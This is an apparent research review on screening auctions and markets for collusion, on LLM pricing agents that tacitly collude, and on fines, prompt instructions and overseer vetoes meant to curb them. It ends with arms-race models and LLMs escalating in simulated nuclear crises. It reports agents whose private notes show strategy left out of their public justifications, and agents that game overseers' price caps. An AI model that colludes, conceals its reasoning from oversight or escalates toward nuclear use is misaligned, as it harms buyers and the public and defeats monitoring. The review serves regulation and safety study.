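More data would do little to lower the threshold needed to avoid flagging honest pairs. Suppose that ten of 100 honest pairs really do bid with a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because they rely on the same data. In a short record, some of the other pairs will also look correlated by chance. A longer record removes those chance correlations, but the ten pairs stay at 0.6, so any threshold below 0.6 still flags at least 10% of honest pairs. In the Ethereum data, for 55 pairs with long shared records, using 3,000 rounds instead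 of 100 reduced the correlation that chance alone could produce from 0.15 to 0.03, but the threshold that 95% of the pairs stayed below fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

Many of the most closely correlated identities belonged to a single operator, which is legal. Removing the known cases left a threshold of 0.81. Also removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered it to 0.50, but some of those pairs may have been genuine competitors. The remaining pairs may still include undetected colluders, which would make the threshold too high. Xu and colleagues estimate that even with a threshold of 0.50, five coordinated bidders could cost sellers about 4.6% of their revenue without crossing it.

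### What a bidder could have earned

Joint data can also be used without measuring correlation. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) compares each bid with the lowest rival bid in auctions where a government buys from the lowest bidder. Across about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national auctions in Japan, surprisingly few losing bids were just above the winning one.

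This is suspicious because the winners could have charged more and still won. If firms are competing, raising every bid by a fraction *x* should lose them enough contracts to cancel the gain:

share of auctions won ≥ (1 + *x*) × share they would still win with the higher bids

Suppose a group of firms wins with 3,000 of its 10,000 bids. If the firms were all choosing their most profitable bids, raising each bid by 2% would have reduced the group's wins to about 2,941 or fewer. If the group would still have won 2,995 times, and luck can't explain the difference, the firms were not all choosing their most profitable bids.

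The regret audit has trouble with unknown costs because a high cost could explain a high price. A high cost does not excuse the firms here, because the formula already makes the assumption most favorable to them, that the work costs nothing. The more a contract costs to fulfil, the less profit a firm gives up by losing it, and the more attractive a higher bid becomes.

A lower bid would often have been attractive too, because a 2% cut would have more than quadrupled a firm's chance of winning. This part of the test depends on costs, since a firm with a margin of 1% would lose money on the contracts it gained. The auditor therefore has to decide which margins are plausible. Together, the tests of higher and lower bids give an upper limit on the share of bids that could have been competitive.

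The screen allows firms to have similar costs or to know things the auditor doesn't. Two builders who buy from the same quarry might submit highly correlated bids and still pass. But Chassang and colleagues assume that winning one contract does not affect the cost of the next, which would be wrong for a firm that is short of workers or learns on the job. They also assume firms judge their chances correctly on average, which is more plausible when all bids become public after the auction, as they do in Japan.

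Failing the test does not prove collusion, but investigations by Japan's competition authority provide a check on the test. The authority accused four groups of firms of rigging bids in the national auctions. After the investigations began, the gap above the winning bid disappeared in three of the groups. It remained in the fourth, the suppliers of pre-stressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

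### Who wins the close contests

Other screens use auctions that were nearly tied. Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, describe Japanese auctions in which the government keeps its maximum price secret and asks for new bids if all the first ones exceed it. When the two lowest first bids are almost tied, competing firms should be about equally likely to bid lowest in the second round. Yet the lowest bidder in the first round was lowest again more than 95% of the time. The firms in second and third place swapped about half the time, as one would expect if only the winner had been chosen in advance.

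The same reasoning applies to incumbents, the firms that already hold a contract. They may win often because they have lower costs, but if firms are competing, narrow winners should still be incumbents about as often as narrow losers are. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati colluded so that each kept supplying the same school districts with milk. Most narrow winners there were incumbents, compared with about a fifth of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio, the two groups were about equally likely to be incumbents.

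Cartels often include only some of the bidders, so an auditor may not know which ones to compare. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) deals with this by calculating screening statistics for every group of three firms that had met in at least three auctions.

Firms can also learn to pass a screen. Kawai and Nakabayashi tracked firms after an intervention and found that their bids no longer failed the screen, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had begun to hide it. Screening can still be worthwhile. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) study tests that competitive firms almost always pass and show that, even when cartels adapt, using them does not make new forms of collusion possible or hurt competitive industries.

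A suspicious pattern is often not enough for legal action in the US, but the buyer can respond by changing the auction. Chassang and Kawai report that when Japanese municipalities set a *minimum* price, winning bids fell in auctions that were probably rigged, likely because a cartel could no longer punish a disloyal member with a severe price war. Adding subjective quality scores to another set of auctions also lowered prices, because cartel members could no longer be sure that the bidder they had chosen would win.

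### When both sellers ask the same model

Firms can also coordinate without meaning to if they take advice from the same source. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, model two sellers who ask one language model whether to charge a high or a low price. In their main example, a seller's profits are:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges high** | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Seller charges low** | 3.5 | 2 |

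A low price earns a seller 0.5 more than a high price, whatever the rival charges. But the same model advises both sellers, and at any given time it favours either high or low prices. Each seller's recommendation matches the price the model favours with some probability, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. Suppose the model is equally likely to favour either price and fidelity is 90%. Both sellers then usually get the same recommendation, so a seller told to charge the high price earns 2.73 on average, while one told to charge the low price earns 2.27. If the provider retrains the model on both sellers' results, high prices appear to work better, so the model recommends them more often.

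At a fidelity of 70%, the sellers' recommendations differ more often and the averages reverse, to 2.37 for high prices and 2.63 for low ones. In this example, the model always ends up recommending low prices when fidelity is below about 79%. Above that threshold, the outcome depends on how the model leaned at the start. At 85% fidelity, it settles on mostly high prices if it initially leaned high at least about 15% of the time.

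Neither seller threatens the other, and the recommendations don't depend on past prices. A regret audit could still detect the problem, since each seller passes up 0.5 whenever it charges the high price.

Two ordinary choices make high prices more likely in this model. Businesses often set the temperature low so that recommendations are consistent, which raises fidelity. Providers also retrain rarely, which averages out chance results that might otherwise have pushed the model towards low prices. Cao and Hu ran simulations with a fidelity of 85% and a model that started out undecided. High prices resulted in 15% of runs when the model retrained after every round, and in all runs when it retrained after every 64 rounds.

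Fidelity also depends on whether sellers follow the advice. The hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn* subscribed to the same pricing service and were free to reject its recommendations. But the antitrust scholar Hovenkamp writes in *algorithmic price fixing* that they followed the recommendations most of the time.

The retraining step is the least convincing part of the theory. Cao and Hu argue that a provider could infer which advice was profitable from whether sellers kept following it, but a general-purpose model learns from much more than two sellers' profits. The theory also requires a high correlation between the model's recommendations to the two sellers. It is one-third for an undecided model at the 79% threshold, while Xu and colleagues measured 0.053. The comparison is rough because their figure excludes common reactions to public information, which could also align prices.

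In June 2026 Cao and Hu retitled their paper *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* and dropped the word "collusion" from its abstract. According to the new abstract, using different AI providers, adding noise to the recommendations or following them less often would each push prices towards the competitive level. But in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing a larger model with a smaller one could reinforce collusion, because the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. Mixing providers also does not reliably stop sellers from dividing a market among themselves.

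A shared model can raise prices even without retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) considers two firms that predict which customers need a discount. Suppose each firm mistakenly offers a discount to 20% of the customers who would have paid full price. If the mistakes are independent, 36% of these customers get at least one discount, compared with 20% if both firms use the same model.

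Jo and colleagues prove that customers are worse off the more the firms' mistakes coincide, as long as both firms follow their models' predictions. They also find that a firm will sometimes choose a less accurate model because it agrees more often with its rival's. Under US law, choosing the same model as a rival because it is the best available is unlikely to be illegal. But knowingly choosing a less accurate model could count as evidence of coordination, because it would make little sense for a firm acting alone. An investigator could look for this by comparing the chosen model with the alternatives the firm rejected.

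### Counting decision-makers

The strongest apparent evidence of conspiracy in the Ethereum data had an innocent explanation. Five pairs of identities had bids with correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never took the lead from each other because each pair belonged to one operator. Xu and colleagues therefore propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market, without trying to prove why some participants act alike.

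The result affects measures of concentration such as the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. Four bidders with 25% each give an index of 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If two of them turn out to be the same firm, the index rises by 50% to 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375.

On one day of Ethereum auctions, grouping 40 bidding identities under 23 operators raised the concentration index by 247.5%, from 0.066 to 0.228. This is equivalent to going from about 15 equal bidders to between four and five. Also grouping identities that behaved alike reduced the count from 23 to 20 and brought the total increase to 324.5%.

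These figures describe how often each bidder held the top bid, not how many auctions it won. Only half of the builders in the full labelled data had ownership labels, because a builder had to win a block before anyone could identify its operator. Grouping by behavior can help fill the gaps, but it is unreliable alone. In one test, it split a single operator's five identities and merged two operators labelled as separate.

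A regulator can act on a count like this without proving a conspiracy. The CMA, for example, dealt with concentration directly when it ordered a cement producer to sell a plant. A count can also show when a market with 40 names has fewer than 40 competitors.

It is less clear how to count separate firms that use the same language model. Counting them as one would exaggerate a residual correlation of 0.053, but counting them as two would ignore any influence the model has on both. Ownership records would not show the connection, so the regulator would have to find out which model each firm uses. Counting would not help with the two sellers who charge 8 every week under a threat of punishment. They would be correctly counted as two independent decision-makers, but their prices never vary, so there is no correlation to measure.

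## Do penalties for the pattern work better than instructions to the agents?

A regulator who cannot find out why two sellers both charge 8 can still make that price less profitable by penalizing it. When language models set the prices, an easier option is to tell them in their prompts not to collude. In experiments, penalties have usually worked better than instructions, but some models obey a one-sentence instruction, and some penalties have had almost no effect.

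### How large does a penalty have to be?

The two sellers with a cost of 2 each earn 30 a week when both charge 8 and 24 when both charge 6, so collusion is worth 6 a week to each. Suppose a regulator detects the pattern with probability *p* in any given week and then takes a sanction *S* from each seller. Colluding now earns 30 − *pS* a week on average, which is no better than competing if *pS* is at least 6. In general, a penalty deters collusion if:

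detection probability × sanction ≥ gain from collusion

If the regulator has a 0.2 probability of detecting collusion each week, the sanction must be at least 30, because the sellers collude for five weeks on average before they are detected and each gains 30 in that time. At a probability of 0.02, the sanction would have to be 300, or ten weeks of collusive profit, which a small firm might be unable to pay.

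Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, state this condition and build a system of fines around it. They call the condition sufficient, and a smaller sanction can be enough for impatient sellers. At a discount factor of 0.9, any sanction above 24 makes cutting the price more profitable than staying at 8, provided the seller that cuts escapes the sanction. At a discount factor of 0.998, the threshold is almost 30 again.

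Like the penalty Posner proposed, these fines would fall on the innocent sellers whose cost is 4 if the detector checked only prices. Fines averaging 6 a week would take these sellers' money without changing any price, because they would still earn more by charging 8 than by charging 6.

A fixed fine also gives a cartel no reason to lower its price. If the fine is 20, the sellers expect to pay 4 a week to gain 6, and charging 7 instead of 8 would not reduce the fine. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* cites a model by Harrington in which fixed fines do not affect the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

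### Fines for dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested their system on pairs of firms run by language models. In every round, each firm decides how much to produce of two goods. The price of a good is 100 minus half its total output. One firm makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, while the other firm's costs are the reverse. The firms cannot send each other messages, but they see past quantities and prices and keep notes from round to round. In earlier research with the same market, each firm often ended up making about 80 units of the good it could make more cheaply and 5 of the other.

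The experiment paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six configurations, three with identical models and three mixed. Each configuration played 15 times under each of three conditions, for 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited firms from coordinating output, restricting it to raise prices, or specialising in one product while leaving the other to the competitor. The prompt also warned that regulators might monitor the firms' decisions, but nothing happened to firms that ignored the prohibition.

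The third condition added enforcement. A simple program looked for four warning signs:

- both firms changing their output in the same direction at once
- the firms' quantities staying unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominating the market for a good
- a firm concentrating on one good

A firm first received a warning, which cost it nothing. If the problem continued, the firm paid a fine of 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. The final penalty was suspension, which stopped the firm from producing anything. Warnings expired, and firms that returned to acceptable behavior could earn credits that reduced their fines. Before each round, both firms received a notice of their own status, their rival's status and how to recover.

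By the deterrence condition, a 35% fine on the two sellers' weekly profit of 30 would deter them only if the regulator detected them at least 57% of the time. A 100% fine would require detection at least 20% of the time. Detection was much more likely than that in the experiment, at least for an obvious division of the market, because the program saw every quantity and applied fixed thresholds.

The researchers rated each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion), based on how much more specialised the firms were and how much more concentrated the markets were than in the one-shot equilibrium.

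| | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Sanctions lowered the average tier in all six configurations. The prohibition had a small effect on average but larger effects on some models. It lowered the tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

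### Did the fines help buyers?

The sanctions clearly made the firms divide the market less. Whether buyers benefited is uncertain, because the detector penalised specialisation and concentration, the same two things the severity tiers measure. Byrd's spoofing experiment had a similar weakness, because it used the same detector to train and test the trading program. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also chose the details of their sanctions by discarding versions that failed to reduce severe collusion as measured by the tiers, although they then used new runs for the final comparison.

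The scale can rate an outcome as collusive even when prices and profits are lower than under competition. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other, and both goods sell for 63.33. If each firm makes 80 and 5 instead, the price falls to 57.50 and each firm's profit falls slightly, from 1,444 to 1,438 a round. The scale rates this as severe collusion. Some specialisation is also efficient here, because every unit that moves to the cheaper producer saves 10.

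If each firm makes 30 units of each good, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,500 a round, more than in the one-shot equilibrium. But neither firm specialises or dominates a market, so this ordinary cartel would be in tier 0. The detector might pick up that the firms' quantities were unusually similar, but the measure of success would still show no collusion.

The evidence from profits is also inconclusive. Profits fell under the sanctions, but fines may account for some of the fall. The reported measure of excess profit also appears to compare profit from a whole run with the equilibrium profit from a single round, about 2,889 for the two firms combined. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, even the firms without rules averaged less than the equilibrium profit per round.

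The program imposed sanctions in 81 of the 90 runs, with 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total, so the threat of sanctions usually did not deter the firms from the start. The first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. The firms seem to have changed course mostly after a warning or fine, and changing course is much easier when the sanction arrives within a few rounds than when a court case takes years.

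The notices themselves may also have helped. Every round, they told firms to "diversify across commodities", a more specific instruction than the written prohibition, and reported the firms' progress. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

### Some instructions work and some fines do not

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* compares a warning with a penalty in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market. The sellers ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 and received the instruction to avoid undermining profitability that had produced the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Without any intervention, the price-based collusion index averaged 0.57. A warning in the prompt about a regulator and possible penalties reduced it to 0.24. Deducting damages from the sellers' profits reduced it to 0.08, even though the sellers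 did not know about the damages and saw only the lower profits. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs.

The damages grew with how far and how long prices stayed above the competitive level. Under the experiment's formula, a seller that kept charging the monopoly price would pay about 16 a round in damages and gain about 11. But at 1.73, the average price without intervention, it would pay only about 5 and gain about 9. The two sellers could therefore have kept profiting at that price, yet the average fell to 1.51, a drop that the deterrence condition alone does not explain.

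Such a penalty would be hard to copy in a real market. The experimenters knew the competitive price, which regulators often don't, and they deducted the *expected* damages a little at a time. A real firm might pay nothing for years and then receive one large fine, and a pricing program would learn much less from that.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that fines hardly worked. Two sellers used a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and a third copy set the fines. The average price fell from 1.67 to 1.64, a change well within the margin of error. This is unsurprising, because the third copy was prompted to fine the sellers as little as possible. The fines averaged about 4% of profit, or roughly a quarter of what the sellers gained from high prices.

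The damages in the DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment averaged only about 5% of profit in the final rounds, but by then prices were close to the competitive level. A penalty's average size is therefore a poor measure of whether it works. A more useful measure is how much more a seller would pay in damages if it raised its price.

In the same study, the effects of instructions varied widely between models. Telling the small DeepSeek model to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90, while its profit fell. Adding Wikipedia's description of a cartel raised the price to 2.07, above the monopoly level. The model seems to have become worse at pricing, which hurt both buyers and sellers. For the larger GPT-5.4, the instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price from 1.55 to 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price.

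The written prohibition in *Institutional AI* might therefore have worked better with more capable models. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to include such an instruction. Even if a regulator required it, the firm could weaken it with other wording. Fish and colleagues suggest that models might learn to collude from published antitrust cases. If so, a detailed description of the offence could make collusion more likely.

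### Logging, revision and veto

An overseer can also intervene while an agent is choosing its price. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested three kinds of oversight in a repeated market with two sellers: recording the prices without interfering, asking a seller to revise its price once, and vetoing the price.

No method was best for every model. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's price to the competitive level, while a request to revise pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's price below it. GPT-5.4 mini's price stayed above that level under all three methods. A regulator that tested the methods on one model could easily choose the wrong method for another.

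The sellers' private notes help explain the differences. GPT-5.4 mini's notes described the overseer's price cap as a limit to stay just under, so the outcome depended on where the overseer set it. DeepSeek-Chat V3's notes described the cap as a target to exceed. Claude Sonnet 4's notes described it as something the seller had discovered about the market.

An auditor could not rely on the sellers' explanations to detect this. Some public justifications left out strategic reasoning found in the private notes, and in other cases the notes did not reveal the strategy either. A structured form in which sellers reported their own conduct was the clearest of the three sources, but it was not reliable for every model.

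### Changing the market instead

A regulator can also make collusion less profitable without detecting it, for example by bringing in another seller. In the DeepSeek-V3.1 experiment, the researcher added a third seller whose price varied randomly around 1.47, the old competitive price. The two language-model sellers lowered their average price from 1.73 to about 1.33. Some of this drop was ordinary competition, since an extra seller of this kind lowers the equilibrium price to 1.39. The random seller also could not learn to collude, whereas a real competitor might.

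Adding one competitor may not be enough to prevent collusion if that competitor can plan ahead. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, collusion raised prices by 22% with two patient language-model sellers and by 36% with three. The increase fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. Lee and Park found that three proprietary models all kept prices above the competitive level in markets with three sellers.

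A new competitor has disrupted coordination between human managers too. Idowu and colleagues describe the French mobile phone market, where three operators had avoided offering low-cost plans that would draw customers away from their main brands. When Free Mobile entered in 2012, all three launched cheaper brands to protect their market share.

An online marketplace could instead change how it ranks sellers. If it showed buyers only the cheaper of the two sellers, a seller who charged 6 while the other charged 8 would make all 11 sales instead of 9, and earn 44 in the first week instead of 36. The permanent threat could then sustain a price of 8 only if the discount factor were at least 0.7, up from 0.5. Sellers with a weekly discount factor of 0.998 could still collude easily. The rule might do more against programs that have merely failed to learn that a price cut pays, because it increases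 the reward for trying one.

Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open ascending auctions make collusion easier, because bidders can signal their intentions and immediately punish anyone who stops colluding. With sealed bids, a cartel member can undercut the others before they can respond, but the others can still retaliate in the next auction. The two sellers already set their prices without seeing each other's choice, and the threat of retaliation works because each finds out afterwards.

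Hiding information can make retaliation harder. The European Commission persuaded container shipping companies to stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, so that each would know less about what its rivals intended. The RealPage settlement restricts data for similar reasons. But hiding prices would not always be enough, because Q-learning sellers can reach high prices without seeing what a rival charges.

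### Sanctions when agents can change their names

Idowu and colleagues list five methods that people use against collusion: sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design, and governance measures such as independent oversight. They ask how each could apply to AI agents. A major difficulty is that if a regulator bans an agent, the developer can release a slightly altered copy under a new name, such as a "Model A.1" that differs from "Model A" in 1% of its parameters.

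Penalties that build up over time have a serious weakness if agents can change their identities. The penalty ladder in *Institutional AI* starts with a warning that carries no fine, so if the two sellers could register under new names after every warning, they would never pay a fine, however often the regulator detected them. Reputation scores and permanent bans have the same weakness.

A regulator can avoid this by fining the company that receives the profit. Antitrust authorities already do so. In 2016, the European Commission fined a cartel of truck makers €2.93 billion. On a platform where anyone can open an account, the operator might not know who owns an agent, but it could require a deposit at least as large as the sanction, which is 30 in the two-seller example. But a deposit also discourages new sellers, whose entry could lower prices.

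The effect of penalties applied during training doesn't depend on an agent's name either, because a copy of the agent keeps what the original learned. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues with Q-learning programs that set prices for competing platforms. The experimenters penalised a program during training when its price exceeded the market average, and collusion almost disappeared once the penalty was large enough. A developer could still undo the effect by retraining the program.

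Leniency is harder to apply to pricing programs. In the truck case, the manufacturer MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Such a confession requires someone who knows about the collusion, but a pricing program may have learned to keep prices high without representing this as collusion.

Banerjee proposes rewarding a price cut instead of a confession, an idea Idowu and colleagues also describe. If one seller cuts its price and the others retaliate, the regulator makes up some of the first seller's lost revenue. If the first of our two sellers cuts its price to 6, it earns 36 that week. The second then also drops to 6, which would leave the first with 24, but the regulator raises this to 30. The first seller has gained from the cut, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. In theory, both sellers anticipate this and start competing immediately, so the regulator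 never has to pay.

However, charging 6 is also the second seller's best honest reply, so an ordinary price war could trigger the payment. Sellers might even take turns raising and then cutting prices to collect it. A seller that could change its name could repeatedly claim to be the first to cut.

Monitoring may work better for software than for people. A platform can record every message and action, and it can audit agents at random so that they cannot prepare. An inspector can also test a copy of an agent.

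Copying can also make adding competitors ineffective, since one operator could run all five sellers in a market under different names. A platform that relies on new competitors therefore has to count independent decision-makers rather than accounts.

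## How does the problem change when the pattern is escalation?

Colluding sellers do harm by keeping a price steady, whereas an escalating conflict does harm by growing, which can happen even when each reply is only slightly larger than the last. Suppose two states, A and B, trade strikes, and A opens with one of size 10. If each side answers with a strike 20% larger than the one it just received, B replies with 12, A with 14.4 and B with 17.3. The tenth reply has a size of 62, about six times the opening strike.

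The result depends on how strongly both sides respond:

| A's response rate | B's response rate | The two rates multiplied | Size of the tenth reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 62 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |

The conflict grows if the product of the two rates is more than 1 and dies down if it is less than 1. A follows the same policy in the first three rows, so whether that policy is safe or dangerous depends on B's policy.

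A conflict can escalate even if neither side wants it to. Suppose both sides mean to respond in kind, but each overestimates the damage it has suffered by 20%. Each response then does 1.2 times as much damage as the one before, though both sides believe they are being proportionate.

### Richardson's arms race

According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the Quaker physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began describing the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His best-known model follows two nations' levels of arms, *x* and *y*:

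change in *x* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

change in *y* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* are how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms, and *α* and *β* are how much the cost and fatigue of its own arms hold it back. The last terms, *g* and *h*, are standing grievances, which are negative if a nation is content. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that the two nations' arms levels settle only if *αβ* is greater than *kl*.

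Dividing both sides by *αβ* gives the same test as for the exchange of strikes, that (*k*/*α*) × (*l*/*β*) must be less than 1. The ratio *k*/*α* is a response rate because it is the amount of extra arms the first nation eventually holds for each unit the second holds.

Passing the test does not guarantee a low level of arms. If *α*, *β* and both grievances are all 1, response rates of 1.2 and 0.8 lead to levels of 55 and 45. With both response rates at 0.5, each nation levels off at 2.

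Two contented nations can also get into an arms race. Suppose both have a response rate of 1.2 and a grievance of −1. If each starts with an arms level of 4, both disarm, but if each starts with 6, both keep building. Richardson suspected that defensiveness causes much of what people blame on aggression.

Smith notes that adding a third nation can destabilize a stable pair. Suppose each of three nations responds to each of the others at a rate of 0.6. Any two of them alone would be stable, because 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.36, well below 1. With all three present, each responds to two rivals, for a combined rate of 1.2, and the arms race escalates.

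Richardson tried his model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increase rose almost linearly with the total, as the model predicts. But the line is fitted to only four data points, and Smith notes that a military-industrial complex inside each country could produce the same growth without any reaction to rivals. Later research has found only limited evidence for stable equations of this type. The model seemed to fit India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997, but stopped fitting at about the time both went nuclear. It is therefore more useful for showing how moderate policies combine than for predicting a particular arms race.

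### Arming out of fear

*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why nations that want only safety may respond so strongly. The security dilemma is that steps a state takes to protect itself tend to make other states less secure. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the Persian-Afghan border. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone built one. If both built railways, the advantages would cancel out at considerable expense. The memo concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would.

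Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A treaty can then restrict offensive forces and leave defensive ones alone. The distinction is often disputed, though. In 1932, for example, Germany claimed that even France's forts were offensive.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* discusses what Jervis called the "spiral model", in which states that seek only security still fuel competition. A rule based on intent, like the one against spoofing, would miss this kind of arms race because none of the states intends aggression.

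### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let eight simulated nations interact for 14 days. In each run, one language model played all eight, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, with ten runs from each of three starting situations. They scored every action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, with posturing at 4 and violence at 28.

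GPT-3.5 escalated most among the models with safety training. When the game began without any conflict, its average daily escalation score per nation rose from 10 to 26. That averages about 7% a day over two weeks, but in some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day. All the models built up their militaries, although the game rewarded disarmament with benefits such as political stability. However, most of the increases in score between the start and end of the game could have been due to chance, and the models are now several generations old.

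A short instruction can reduce this tendency. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the conflict-free version with a small Mistral model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average score from 6.37 to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear strikes. The score still climbed to 6.5 by the last day, compared with 11.1 without the instruction. All eight nations received the same prompt, so the experiment did not test what happens when only one holds back.

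Kenneth Payne's simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* provide some evidence on that question. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders in 21 two-sided games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions without seeing the other's choice. Payne scored the actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but gave the models only descriptions of them.

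In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back. Its median peak escalation was 175, the value for moving nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four of these games against other models. When it played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and the game ran for the full 40 turns. Restraint kept the crisis small between two copies but was a losing strategy against more aggressive rivals. Threats did little to calm a crisis, as opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions.

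The rules of the game explain part of this. Territory moves towards whichever side takes the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead in territory wins. A player that responds with a less escalatory action therefore loses territory automatically, which does not always happen in a real crisis.

Newer models still differ widely in how much they escalate. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulates a dispute among allies over Greenland, in which Kimi K2.6 escalated most and Claude Opus 4.7 least. Presenting the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. However, the study counts how often a model takes an escalatory action, so its results don't show whether each reply is larger than the last.

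### A leap or a climb?

Some of the most alarming results concern a single, plainly escalatory choice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) scripted nine rounds of a contest and asked nine models to choose only the tenth move. Each model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Even when that side was already winning, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of English runs, but never when the prompt was in Japanese.

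*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also tested single decisions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use them in fewer than 2%. The average rate for threats and use combined was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States.

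The answers also varied between runs. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether experts would be more consistent.

All three of the 2026 nuclear studies tested GPT-5.2. The model recommended a launch almost every time in Touchent's contest, chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. A regulator who relied on any one of these tests would be misled.

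A rule about single actions can still cover a nuclear launch. An operator can deny the software any means of launching, or require a person to approve. Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of such decisions. But a model's advice could influence the person in charge.

Escalation in small steps is harder to prohibit. On Payne's ladder, a nuclear strike on a military target is eleven rungs above large military exercises. If each side went one rung above the other's last action, the eleventh response to an exercise would be a nuclear strike. Payne found that the models generally moved through the intermediate rungs, although deadlines could lead them to skip some. In one game, GPT-5.2 went from a conventional assault to a series of nuclear strikes, nine rungs higher, in a single turn.

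None of these figures gives a model's response rate. Researchers could measure it by varying the size of the rival's last move, holding the rest of a crisis scenario fixed, and recording the model's replies, much as the pricing audits forced a seller to change its price.

### What could the two sides agree to forbid?

A limit on how far each reply may exceed the previous move would have prevented GPT-5.2's nine-rung leap. But a 20% limit would allow every reply in the exchange of strikes that grew sixfold. Under a 5% limit, the same growth would take about 37 replies instead of ten, and automated systems might get through those very quickly. The limit also doesn't restrict the opening move, so an aggressor could begin with a massive attack, knowing in advance the largest reply it would face.

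A ceiling on the overall level stops the climb. With a ceiling of 30, the strikes that began at 10 would have to stop growing after six replies. Some ceilings are easy to recognise, such as a ban on any use of nuclear weapons. However, a ceiling permits everything beneath it, so both sides may settle just below it. The models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark chose nuclear threats far more often than nuclear use, and a ban on use alone would still allow those threats. If the ceiling applies to the two sides' combined activity, an aggressor can use up the allowance and leave its victim unable to reply without breaking the rule.

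If each side had to wait two days before replying, ten replies would take 20 days instead of perhaps a few hours. The response rates would stay the same unless the two sides used the time to reconsider. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A pause would also give the two sides time to explain accidents. In Payne's games, a nuclear-level action sometimes went one to three rungs further than the leader had chosen, and the opponent saw only the result. Such accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war.

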